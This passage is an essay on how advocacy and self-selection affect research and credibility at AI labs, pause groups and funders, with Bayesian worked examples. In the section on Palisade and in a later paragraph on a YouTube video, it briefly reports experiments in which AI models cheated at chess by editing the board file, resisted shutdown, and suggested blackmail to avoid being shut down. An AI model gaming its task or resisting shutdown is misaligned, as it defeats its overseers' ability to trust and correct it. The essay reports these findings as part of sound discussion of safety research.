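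But the lab can't count on the right people applying. Prendergast finds that self-selection need not produce the bias an agency wants, and an earlier draft, *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), describes the likely result as "bifurcated", or split in two. A testing team could attract some people who want to catch a dangerous model and others who want to see models released. The team's average view might then look balanced while each result depended heavily on who ran the test.

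### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic screens openly for commitment to its mission. In August 2026, before the company went public, Axios' *Scoop* reported that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions, not a full script. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said it has held culture interviews since it began. Two former employees said the stock question was added later, and candidates' posts show it was in use by 2025. Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

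The question is mainly about values and what a person would do if stopping became necessary. It probably favours some factual beliefs too, since someone who considers AI catastrophe a fantasy would find the scenario silly and the question harder to answer than someone who takes the risk seriously. The interview may therefore partly offset the selection effect in the worked example by keeping out the least worried applicants. But it can't bring in people who think Anthropic shouldn't be building such systems at all, because most of them never apply.

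The interview may also reward rehearsed answers over honest ones. One candidate wrote on an anonymous site that they had admitted they would not be happy to see the stock go to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like this. If that account is accurate, the candidate was penalized for an honest answer that almost any shareholder could have given. Axios also cites reports that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Once the question is public, a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has prepared. How employees arrange their own equity would be better evidence of whether they could accept a loss.

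### Cremer's objections to value alignment

In 2020 the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer criticized effective altruism for preferring to hire and fund "value-aligned" people. Cremer accepted that people who agree work together smoothly and get more done in the short term. But Cremer argued that the movement was trying to answer difficult questions about how to do good, would inevitably make mistakes, and needed people who disagreed strongly enough to notice them. Cremer also said that its organizations constantly used "value-aligned" without clearly defining it. The term could mean supporting the movement, working on the most important problems, or sharing a whole worldview.

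Cremer thought the problem would get worse by itself, because leaders choose staff and grant recipients who think as they do, and some of those people become leaders. As the typical member becomes easier to recognize, people who don't fit leave or never join. Minor criticism remains welcome and reassures everyone that the movement is open-minded, but people with deeper objections risk seeming not to have understood. Some members told Cremer that they shared these worries but kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding.

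As evidence, Cremer cited surveys in which the share of effective altruists favouring consequentialism, the view that actions are right or wrong because of their outcomes, reached 81% in 2019. Among philosophers it was about 23%. The gap is weak evidence of groupthink because, as one reader pointed out, a movement devoted to achieving the best outcomes will attract consequentialists. Cremer acknowledged that the data were sparse, and asked the movement to define value alignment and measure how much of it was useful.

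Another reader replied that people working to reduce existential risk are more like an interest group than a government. They speak up for future generations and don't decide humanity's future alone, the reader argued, so it is acceptable for them to be efficient and alike. This is a fair defence of a campaign, because other people can contest its claims. It is a weaker defence of a funder that decides which research happens, or of a lab whose decisions could affect everyone before outsiders can object.

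### Where disagreement matters most

Shared beliefs do the least harm when the job is to carry out a decision. A pause group can reasonably expect its organizers and spokespeople to support a pause, just as a lab can expect its product engineers to want the product to work. The American government makes a similar distinction. Spenkuch and colleagues found that presidents fill the political posts, about 0.24% of the positions studied, largely with people from their own party, while the party balance of the permanent civil service hardly changes between presidents.

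Disagreement is most useful in jobs where people make judgements that their colleagues will act on but can't easily check. At a lab, these jobs include testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding what the results mean. A lab that staffs such a team only with people who already trust its safety plan will probably test its models less thoroughly. A pause group has the same need for disagreement from whoever studies whether its campaign is working, or whether new evidence makes a pause more or less necessary. That person should want to prevent a catastrophe but needn't be convinced that a pause is the way to do it.

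At funders and forecasting organizations, almost every senior job is of this kind. Funders probably have the most to gain from hiring grantmakers with varied beliefs, because one team with skewed beliefs can affect a whole field.

Anyone who hires for these jobs should also consider the views of people who chose not to join or who left. A lab could ask candidates who turned down an offer, and employees who resigned, how dangerous they think its work is, and compare their answers with those of current staff. A pause group could do the same with volunteers who stopped participating. A large gap would give the organization some idea of how much of its internal agreement comes from who joins and stays, though it would not show who was right.

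## Whether one organization can both campaign and investigate

A pause group needs people to run its campaign and people to ask whether the campaign is a good idea. In a small group, the same people often do both. Labs have a similar overlap because they study the effects of AI and also lobby over the laws that will govern it.

### Scouts and soldiers

The writer Julia Galef calls people scouts when they want an accurate map of the world and soldiers when they defend a position. Many effective altruists concluded from Galef's book that they should always be scouts. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks this has done harm. In *Scouts need soldiers for their work to be worth anything*, she describes people who thought AI would destroy the world but shook with fear at joining a protest, in case someone photographed them next to an "unnuanced" sign. Her argument has five premises:

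1. Knowledge is worth nothing unless somebody acts on it.
2. Persuasion is one way of acting, and it requires commitment. Nobody would want a malaria bednet to hesitate over whether bednets work.
3. One person can do both jobs at different times. Elmore says she designed her group's campaigns as a scout, plans each protest as an officer, and attends it as a soldier.
4. Repeating the message of an organization you trust is unlikely to damage your ability to think.
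5. Some actions don't need a precise map. Elmore calls asking for more time for safety research and regulation "kind of a no-brainer".

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is plausible for a rally or a leaflet, although one critic replied that in politics a bad fight can be worse than none.

As evidence that she can switch roles, Elmore says she has noticed no damage to her thinking and believes her map has improved. An animal welfare campaigner agreed, saying that good campaigning means constantly switching between observing and acting. But people are poor judges of their own bias, and at the debating tournaments, preparing a case for just 15 minutes shifted beliefs by a few points. Shifts that small suggest Elmore is probably right that an afternoon at a protest won't ruin anyone's judgement. The danger is greater for someone who leads a campaign for years. Galef's metaphor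 also suggests a division of labour that Elmore's account leaves out, since armies usually give scouting and fighting to different people.

A rough estimate is good enough when it is far from the point where the decision would change. Suppose a successful campaign for a pause does as much good if a pause lowers the risk from AI as it does harm if a pause raises the risk. Campaigning is then worthwhile whenever the chance that a pause lowers the risk is above 50%. A group that puts this chance at 90% could be overconfident by 25 points and still be right to campaign, while a group that puts it at 60% would be wrong to campaign if it were overconfident by 15 points.

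Elmore's critics think the decision whether to push for a pause is fairly close. One listed ways a pause could do harm, even judged on safety alone. The countries that paused might fall behind China. Computer chips might pile up during the pause and allow a sudden burst of progress afterwards. Labs might move to countries with weaker oversight, and an early campaign might polarize the issue before the risks were clear. The critic wasn't sure that a pause was wrong, but objected to Elmore's suggestion that opponents were merely squeamish about persuasion, because some had examined the question as carefully as she had and reached a different conclusion.

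An organization that starts campaigning may also never return to investigating, because someone has to decide when to do so and a busy campaign always has more urgent work. In 2026 PauseAI, the separate international group, published a list of five ways its movement could fail, with a warning sign for each. The movement could be seen as a Western campaign that would let China win, be seen as opposed to technology, drift from its mission, become associated with violence, or take money from better projects. This is more self-examination than most campaigns publish, but the list doesn't include the possibility that a pause would make AI more dangerous, so it has no warning sign that would prompt anyone to check.

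### Choosing studies for what they will show

Campaigning can damage research even if nobody lies, for example by influencing what gets studied. Palisade Research, a non-profit, tests whether AI models evade human control. In one experiment, some models that were losing at chess edited the file that recorded the board. Others tried to replace their opponent or get moves from a chess program. Palisade has also studied models that resist being shut down.

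A critic in an online discussion said that anyone who knew Palisade's views could roughly guess its results, and suggested calling the work "motivated research". A Palisade researcher replied that scientists who suspected that cigarettes cause cancer also had a view, and that their results were predictable because the view was correct. The researcher said the important question was whether those scientists reported negative results and avoided overstating positive ones. The researcher added that Palisade publishes its transcripts and code, and that it doesn't consider current models dangerous in the way it most fears. The researcher also reported being unable to predict exactly which models would cheat.

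This is a good answer to the charge that Palisade rigs its results, but a weaker one to the worry about which experiments it runs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 of 20 possible test situations. A safety group with a good instinct for trouble tests five situations, including those four, and reports misbehaviour in 80% of them. A lab tests five ordinary situations and reports none. Both publish every result and all their code, yet their rates are both far from the true 20%. The Palisade researcher called its experiments "existence proofs", which is accurate because they show that a behaviour can occur, not how common it is. Journalists and donors can easily miss that distinction, as can staff who spend every day looking at the failures.

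Palisade also studies how to persuade people. In 2025 its staff held about 65 sessions explaining AI risk to small groups, noting what confused or surprised participants, and revising the explanation. Only about three of these sessions mainly followed the participants' own questions. Testing an explanation this way is a sensible way to improve it, but an organization that learns which findings surprise an audience may start to prefer experiments that produce such findings. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Ladish came to think that research on AI evading control was plentiful and that the field needed communicators. He may be right, but a campaigner is poorly placed to judge when there has been enough research.

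### Coming to believe the slogan

Repeating a simplified message can also change what campaigners themselves think happened. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and reports followed that it would work with the Pentagon. Elmore was already organizing a protest at OpenAI for 12 February, and made ending the Pentagon relationship its immediate demand. In her announcement, she accused OpenAI of changing its charter, which sets out its mission. OpenAI had changed only the rules for users of its public services.

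Elmore explained that she had quoted the charter in an early draft and then begun using the word "charter" for both documents, in writing and aloud. "Hearing her own mistaken language" partly convinced her that OpenAI had crossed a much more serious line than it had. When she discovered the error, she spent hours correcting it wherever she could find it, told the protesters, and added a note to the announcement.

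Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, thought the corrected version was still misleading. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* ("EA" is short for effective altruist), he pointed out that OpenAI had announced work on open-source cybersecurity tools and was discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. OpenAI's policy still banned using its services to develop weapons, and the old policy had never stopped it from signing a separate contract with the military. Three protesters he spoke to the next day were surprised to learn what the work involved.

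Elmore denied intending to mislead and found the accusation hurtful. She said it had not occurred to her that readers would assume the work involved weapons, and that her proofreaders knew the subject too well to notice. The correction replaced "charter" with "usage policy" but kept her own accusation, which she had built around the original word. Another participant, who took no position on her motives, thought an ordinary reader would assume the work involved weapons and that the correction did not change that impression.

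It isn't clear how much campaigning contributed to this. Elmore blamed a careless wording mistake and the rush of organizing, and said she would gladly have sent out a better correction if someone had given her one. A sympathetic critic suspected that running a protest requires a defiance that makes it hard to rethink what the protest is about.

Paid influencers are another source of drift, because their audiences help choose the message. In 2026 the Frame Fellowship supported a dozen or so online creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their work during the fellowship was about AI's effects on society. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million for a single video it paid someone else to make. At a Frame event, the YouTuber Drew Spartz described making a video about an experiment in which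 Anthropic's chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

The new title had some basis in the paper, but it won because more people clicked on it. A group that judges its messages by views will learn what alarms people, which may have little to do with what is likely to happen. Sponsorship doesn't have to dictate a creator's opinions, though. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode paid for by ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it silly to expect AI to kill everyone.

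### When admitting an error is expensive

Withdrawing a false claim hurts a campaign that has already used it in public. The environmental group Greenpeace faced this problem in 1995, after it occupied the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy that Shell planned to sink in the Atlantic. *Greenpeace's Brent Spar apology* (Schoon, 1995) reported that Greenpeace had claimed the buoy could still contain more than 5,000 tons of oil. Shell said it held about 100 tons of oily sludge.

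Greenpeace's figure came from samples that its activists took by lowering containers down the tanks' vent pipes. They concluded that oil filled the top 60 feet, but they had not allowed for the length of the pipes and had probably collected oil trapped inside them. Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace UK, later said that the group had often described its sampling as not definitive. But according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace* (1995), he had given a specific quantity in a letter to Shell's board on 19 June, the day before Shell abandoned its plan.

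Greenpeace discovered the mistake while corresponding with Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian certification body that Shell had hired to assess the buoy's contents. In early September Melchett apologized to Shell in writing. Britain's energy minister called the campaign "completely misleading", and Oil & Gas Journal's editorial *Greenpeace and spar oil* mocked the group's "crackerjack researchers". The Independent's *Better to blunder than to lie* called the error "juvenile science" but gave Greenpeace credit for admitting it, and said that governments rarely do the same.

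Greenpeace's head of science said she was still comfortable opposing the dumping and called the error minor. Keeping that position was defensible because the campaign had relied almost entirely on Shell's own figures for the pollutants on board, and Greenpeace also objected in principle to using the sea as a rubbish dump. The apology was honest, but it came about eleven weeks after the campaign had won. If the error had come to light in mid-June, an admission might have prevented the victory, and we don't know whether Greenpeace would have made one as quickly.

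### The same problem at the labs

Anthropic publishes research on the dangers of AI and also campaigns for laws to reduce them. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, Leicht argues that the company cannot continue to combine three roles: neutral authority on what AI is doing, advocate of particular policies, and political renegade that keeps its distance from the Trump administration. He thinks the role of neutral authority is the most valuable. A lab can see how people use and misuse its models, and it normally has a commercial reason not to raise false alarms, so people would take a warning from a neutral lab unusually seriously.

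Leicht argues that Anthropic's policy advocacy undermines its authority, because opponents discount alarming findings from a company that wants regulation. The company is then tempted to compensate by publishing still more alarming findings. Leicht doesn't accuse Anthropic of exaggerating, and considers its behaviour consistent with its stated beliefs. He is mainly concerned with how others see the company, but the temptation he describes could also affect what its researchers decide to study. He advised Anthropic to do less politics and protect its authority. It has since moved the other way by funding Public First Action.

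Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that his team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relies on reporting by WIRED, also reports that at least one colleague had left, and that unnamed sources thought OpenAI had become reluctant to publish on harms such as job losses. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research there, said when he left in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on everything he considered important. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then broke up Brundage's team and put its economists under the new chief economist.

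OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman said that it had expanded its economic work since hiring the chief economist, and that this work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but had to take responsibility for outcomes because it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world". Kwon's argument resembles Elmore's view that knowledge is for acting on. It may be a good reason to work on a remedy for job losses, but it can also become a reason to withhold a finding until the company has a remedy to announce.

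OpenAI's later publications don't settle the matter. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), released in April, covers 921 occupations and identifies those at risk of automation. Its release shows that the company isn't hiding the whole subject, although it filed the report under "Global Affairs" rather than research. In October, the company's economists released data on how people in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026). Outside researchers can now study some questions that the company might not have chosen, but only with the data it decided to release.

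Labs, like safety groups, sometimes get others to promote their views. According to Futurism, organizers who had endorsed a policy coalition told reporters they had not known that OpenAI founded, funded and directed it. At least two groups withdrew when they found out.

### Why two advocates may find more than one investigator

At Brent Spar, each side helped expose the other's mistakes. A body working for Shell asked the questions that exposed Greenpeace's error. Schoon reported that two government-funded marine scientists wrote to Greenpeace about errors in Shell's case. A report for Shell had wrongly claimed that relatively few species lived in the deep sea, and had ignored the possibility that undersea storms could carry pollution towards the surface.

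*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a general reason why rivals can uncover more evidence than a single neutral investigator can. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out the model. A decision maker can choose A, B or the status quo. Evidence might exist for A and, independently, for B. If only one kind turns up, the decision maker chooses the option it supports. If both or neither turn up, the status quo stays. Searching for either kind costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. Contracts can base pay only on the final decision, not on effort or evidence.

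Suppose a funder must decide whether to support a pause, oppose it or stay out. Each search costs $12,000 and succeeds with probability 0.4.

| | Two rival advocates | One neutral investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Prize needed | $50,000 each, if their side wins | $150,000, if either side wins |
| Expected total pay | $24,000 | $72,000 |

An advocate wins only by finding evidence when the rival finds none, which has a probability of *x*(1 − *x*) = 0.24, so a prize of $50,000 just covers the cost of the search. The investigator who does only one search has a 40% chance of changing the decision. Doing both searches raises the chance to only 48%, because two findings cancel each other out. The second search therefore adds *x*(1 − 2*x*) = 0.08, and the prize must reach $150,000 to make it worth doing. If *x* is 0.5 or more, the second search adds nothing, and no prize is large enough.

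A think tank whose donors reward it for changing policy is in the same position as the investigator. Once it has evidence for one side, it has no reason to look for evidence for the other. The argument applies less to researchers who earn a fixed salary and take pride in being right, because the model leaves out both.

Beniers and colleagues also found that when rivals search over a long period, an advocate who hears that the other side has found evidence may give up, because the best remaining result is a draw. Having them take turns solves this, but the decision takes longer. The funder can hear the case for a pause first and, if it includes evidence, offer the second advocate a reward ($30,000 in this example) for forcing a draw.

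AI policy only partly meets the model's conditions. The model assumes that advocates can't forge or hide evidence, and that each side can search equally well. In practice, the labs hold most of the evidence about their unreleased AI systems, and a pause group can't search for it at all. The two sides also have very unequal funding. And in the model, someone must hear both cases before deciding, whereas a volunteer who watches a ControlAI video or an engineer who reads a lab's internal memo may hear only one.

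### What separation and corrections can do

Putting campaigning and research in separate organizations offers the most protection, because researchers then don't lose their jobs when they find that a campaign is mistaken. This arrangement suits small pause groups. PauseAI already leaves most policy drafting and expert argument to others and concentrates on organizing the public. It still needs someone to read research that might count against a pause, and two organizations with the same donor may share that donor's blind spots. Cunningham did something similar by moving to METR, where he works on methods for measuring what AI can do (METR, *Tom Cunningham*).

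A lab can't hand over all its research in this way, since much of the evidence comes from its own systems and customers. It can put researchers and lobbyists in separate teams, but OpenAI's economists already had their own team when Cunningham complained. It matters more who can block a paper. If the policy department can, separate teams give researchers little independence. Researchers could instead negotiate in advance for the right to publish, as Carlsmith did for much of his writing at Anthropic, with exceptions for security and trade secrets.

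Publishing every result prevents an organization from burying the unwelcome ones, but it doesn't help with questions nobody asked. In the example of the 20 situations, both the safety group and the lab published everything and still misled their readers. They would have done better to let an opponent pick some of the tests, or to pick them at random. If they had drawn five situations at random, on average one would have shown misbehaviour, which matches the true rate of one in five.

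A public corrections page is the easiest remedy, and even a group with one employee can keep one. If it routinely lists small errors, admitting a larger one should seem less unusual. A useful correction also identifies the conclusion readers should reconsider. The note on the PauseAI US announcement corrected "charter" to "usage policy", but it would have helped more to add that OpenAI's known work for the Pentagon was on cybersecurity. Samin's post has a correction near the top that explains what he had claimed about one of the organizers and why he removed it.

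Corrections reach only some of the people who saw the original, as Elmore found when she couldn't contact everyone who had read a flyer. Catching errors beforehand is better, and she planned to have her first employee check everything the group sent out. But she wanted someone thoroughly familiar with the group's work, and her proofreaders had missed the misleading implication because they knew the issue so well. A reader from outside the campaign, ideally one who doubts that a pause is wise, would have been more likely to notice it.

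## How far to trust experts who are also advocates

Most people who hear a claim about AI from a pause group or a lab can't check it, so they have to decide how far to believe the speaker. Whether advocacy makes the public trust an expert less is a separate question from whether it should, because people can keep believing a biased expert whose politics they like, or stop believing an accurate one who has annoyed them.

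### What advocacy does to public trust

Many scientists avoid policy debates for fear of losing credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested that fear on 1,235 American adults, as Jacobs describes in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Everyone read a biography of an invented expert, Dave Wilson, and then one of six Facebook posts by him. In the mildest, he reported a fact about carbon dioxide levels. In others, he discussed the pros and cons of two policies or called for action in general, and in the strongest, he backed either limits on power plant emissions or new nuclear plants. Only the nuclear post made Wilson less credible. The researchers suspected that readers wondered whether he was using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear power.

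One of Kotcher's co-authors wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. According to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*, the experiment didn't test op-eds, rallies or civil disobedience, and people might have judged an institution differently. These gaps matter here because pause groups and labs are institutions, and pause groups hold protests.

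Later experiments suggest that a scientist's credibility depends more on what they advocate than on whether they advocate at all. In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues showed 2,453 Americans a scientist discussing flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather, who either gave only information or also proposed a solution. In their corrected figures (*Correction*, 2019), a controversial proposal lowered the scientist's credibility on flu, raised it on severe weather and made almost no difference on climate change. Much depended on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

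In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), 996 Dutch adults read a professor's article about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found the professor slightly more credible when he urged them to get rid of their tiles and mentioned removing his own. But readers who worried little about climate change tended to find him less credible when he did this, and the plea didn't make more people want to change their gardens. Few people object to replacing tiles with plants, whereas a pause in AI development is probably more contentious, closer to nuclear power.

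Scientists can lose a little credibility by engaging in activism. In *Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists' Activism*, 491 participants rated a scientist who took part in conventional activism as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who only explained science to the public, but found both equally persuasive. In a second study, 636 participants found a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience less credible than one who stuck to teaching and research.

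Experts lose the most trust when they take sides in party politics. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president over Donald Trump. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told half of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. When Zhang offered participants articles about vaccines and new COVID variants, 23% of the Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s, compared with 37% of those who had read about the design. The endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally, but by much less. Biden supporters barely changed their opinion of the journal,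 and hardly anyone changed their opinion of the candidates.

Zhang thinks the results differ from Kotcher's because endorsing a candidate is a stronger form of advocacy than supporting a policy. The experiment measured only immediate reactions, so the damage may have faded. The damage was also two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure there had been one. An endorsement may therefore do less damage to an organization that everyone already regards as partisan.

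Individual scientists also lose credibility when they show their politics. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, had 1,700 Americans rate invented academics whose political leanings showed in their social media posts. Compared with neutral scientists, strongly Republican ones were rated 39% less credible and strongly Democratic ones 11% less. For moderate Republicans and Democrats, the losses were 9% and 7%. A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results.

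These penalties are a poor guide to how much trust the scientists deserved. The experiment gave no reason to think the Republican academics were less accurate than the Democratic ones, and respondents mostly penalized scientists from the other party. *Nature*'s endorsement was evidence about its politics, yet it lowered Trump supporters' confidence in the journal's knowledge even more than in its impartiality.

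### Trust in AI scientists

Americans trust AI scientists less than scientists in general but have been less politically divided over them. In February 2025, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated the trustworthiness of AI scientists at 2.97 out of 5, against 3.56 for scientists in general. The main complaint was that AI scientists' work had unintended consequences. On the full set of questions, liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023.

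The survey didn't distinguish between people at labs, universities and safety groups, and it predates the heavy election spending by AI companies and their critics in 2026. That spending resembles *Nature*'s endorsement more than Wilson's Facebook posts, so it may reduce the trust AI experts had across party lines.

Accusations of bias can also do damage, even when they are unfair. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Portraying the chatbot as politically biased made it less persuasive. If people react to human experts in the same way, a lab or a pause group can make its opponents less persuasive by calling them biased, without answering their evidence.

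### How much a committed source should move a listener

The discount that a committed source deserves depends on how often it would make the same claim if the claim were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from a new AI system is high. A source then says that it is. By Bayes' rule, the listener's new probability should be

0.2*a* / (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*)

where *a* is how often the source says "high" when the risk is high, and *b* is how often it says "high" when the risk is low.

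Suppose a listener starts out 20% confident that the risk is high, and a source would warn of high risk with probability *a* if the risk is high and *b* if it is low. A neutral source might have *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, so its warning raises the listener's confidence to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. A source committed to the alarmed view might have *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.8, so its warning raises the listener's confidence only to 0.19/0.83, or about 23%. The same method gives the effect of hearing a source say the risk is low.

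| Listener starts at 20% | Neutral source | Committed source |
|---|---|---|
| Source says "high" | 69% | 23% |
| Source says "low" | 3% | 6% |

The committed source is slightly better at catching real danger, but it says "high" 83% of the time, so the listener learns little from hearing it again. It says "low" only 17% of the time, and when it does, the listener's estimate falls by more than two thirds. Statements against interest, like this one, are informative because speakers would seldom make them without strong evidence.

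An admission doesn't automatically outweigh a neutral opinion, though. In the table, the neutral source's "low" is still stronger evidence, because the committed source says "low" in one in twenty of the cases where the risk is high. If it did so in only one in a hundred, its "low" would bring the listener's probability that the risk is high down to about 1%.

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the speaker is sincere. An honest campaigner whose beliefs have drifted can have the same *a* and *b* as a cynical one who exaggerates. During an online argument about whether people at AI organizations really care about extinction, one participant said it mostly didn't matter whether someone was dishonest, incompetent or too relaxed about the risk. In each case, the participant would just rely on that person a little less.

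An organization can also earn credibility by reporting results it doesn't like. Suppose a listener thinks an organization is equally likely to be neutral or committed, and that a system has a 20% chance of being high-risk. If the organization rates the system "high", the listener's estimate of that chance rises to 34%. But suppose the organization had earlier rated a different system "low", and that system had also seemed 20% likely to be high-risk. A neutral organization would give that rating 74% of the time and a committed one 17%, so the listener should now be 81% sure that the organization is neutral. A "high" rating for the next system would then raise the listener's estimate from 20% to 50%.

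Organizations could try to gain trust by admitting things that don't weaken their case. A pause group that concedes some chatbots are useful gives little reason to trust it, since any pause group would concede that. PauseAI printed the 5% median beside the 14% average, which is a better sign, because a group that cared only about alarming people would have left out the median.

### Whether readers reward inconvenient results

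Readers trust research less when its author has a conflict of interest. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025), Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how much they trusted various findings, then revealed something about the author's interests. On average, learning of a conflict reduced trust by 28%. They estimate that a conflicted paper is worth 61% as much as one without a conflict. This 39% discount is larger than the drop in trust because readers already suspect some conflicts before anyone discloses them.

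An earlier draft, by Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024), tested results that went against the interest at stake. In one example, a study of a ride-sharing company used the industry's private data. Learning where the data came from reduced trust by 27% when the result favoured the industry and by 13% when it didn't. In another, someone who had written a book arguing that higher taxes help growth published a study of taxes and growth. Economists trusted the study 4% more if it contradicted the book and 5% less if it agreed. The general public trusted it 19% less either way. An organization that publishes inconvenient results may therefore gain the trust of specialists well before it gains anyone else's.

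### A lab that warns of danger

People disagree about whether a lab that says AI is dangerous is speaking against its interest. Suppose the lab benefits from reassuring people, so it says the risk is low 95% of the time when it is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A warning from the lab then raises a listener's probability that the risk is high from 20% to 50%, while a reassurance lowers it only to 17%. Suppose instead that warnings advertise the product by making it sound powerful, so the lab says the risk is high 60% of the time when it is high and 50% of the time when it is low. A warning then raises the listener's probability from 20% to only 23%.

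Anthropic's investor filing discusses existential risk only briefly, which is some evidence against the advertising theory. But a lab may also want regulation, and alarming findings help to get it. Leicht describes how critics seized on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about first making AI systems more transparent and then using the findings to argue for further policies. Leicht thought their suspicion was exaggerated, because anyone who sincerely believes that AI is dangerous will expect more information to strengthen the case for rules. That is a fair defence of Clark's sincerity, but a sincere advocate can still have a high *b*.

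Specific warnings that go against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight than general ones. A lab loses little by talking about the end of the world, but if it reports that its own model failed a safety test and delays the release, it gives up revenue and lets its rivals catch up.

### Former employees

Former employees have seen things that outsiders can't, and they no longer need the lab's salary. Those who still own shares and warn the public anyway are speaking against their financial interest. But some resent how they left, and others now work for the lab's critics. The timing of such a job affects how much it should reduce trust. In the 2024 draft by Barrios and colleagues, trust in a study arguing that chief executives were underpaid fell by 42% if the author was seeking a seat on a company board at the time, and by 30% if the author joined a board two years later. By the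 same reasoning, someone who criticized a lab and joined a campaign years afterwards deserves less suspicion than someone who was already applying for the campaign job when they spoke.

Worried staff are also more likely to leave, so one more worried former employee is weak evidence of what the average employee thinks. Former staff are more useful as witnesses to particular events. For example, OpenAI denied suppressing research, but the allegation is harder to dismiss because Miles Brundage and Tom Cunningham, who held different jobs there, both described trouble publishing.

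### A field that attracts worried people

Most people who go into AI safety were worried before they joined, so their concern is about as informative as a warning from the committed source in the table. It would take about 13 such sources, all saying "high" and making independent errors, to match one neutral source. Because the field is so close-knit, errors are probably far from independent, and an open letter with hundreds of signatures may be only as informative as a few separate opinions.

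Ignoring the specialists would also be a mistake, since they have studied the evidence most closely. People who choose to work on making AI more capable tend to be less worried about the risk to begin with. This kind of self-selection might also partly explain why AI specialists give much higher estimates of the risk than superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records.

An expert's view is more informative when it goes against the views that people in their position tend to be selected for. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, favours faster AI development on balance, yet has put the chance that AI turns out badly for people at 15%. He worries more about concentrated power and a gradual loss of human influence than about a violent takeover. His estimate is stronger evidence of risk than the same figure would be from someone campaigning for a pause.

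Members of a field may be poor judges of how biased it is. Barrios and colleagues told economists about a study of a trading strategy whose author had earned $1 million in consulting fees from a company that used such strategies. Trust fell by 36% among economists who study competition between firms, but by only 15% among financial economists. When the author was instead a paid expert witness writing about supermarket mergers, trust fell by 39% among the financial economists and by 23% among those who study competition. Each group was more forgiving of the conflicts common in its own specialty, and safety researchers and lab staff probably are too.

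### Arguments that anyone can check

Discounting an expert's claims because of their advocacy makes sense when the listener has to take the expert's word, but it doesn't settle an argument whose steps the listener can follow. If a pause campaigner says there is a mistake in a lab's statistics, anyone who can check the calculations should do so and ignore who raised the objection. The same applies when a lab employee claims to have found a flaw in the case for a pause.

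Evidence from medicine suggests that a sponsor's interest matters much less when the method leaves little room for judgement. In the 2024 draft's review of medical research, industry-funded observational studies had 22 times higher odds than independent ones of producing a statistically significant result that favoured the sponsor. For randomized trials, the odds were only 1.3 times higher.

Trust also depends on who controls publication. Chicago Booth reports in *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research* that trust in a study fell by about half when readers learned that the company supplying the data could review the results before publication, and rose by 12% when they learned that the company had given up that right. A lab that wants outsiders to believe a reassuring safety study could let independent researchers run it and promise in advance not to review the results before they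 are published.

An advocate may make only sound arguments but leave out those on the other side. A reader can check all five arguments in a campaign's leaflet, find them correct, and still not know about a sixth that points the other way. The quickest way to find the missing argument is usually to read the campaign's best-informed opponent.

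## Scoring forecasts and saying in advance what would change one's mind

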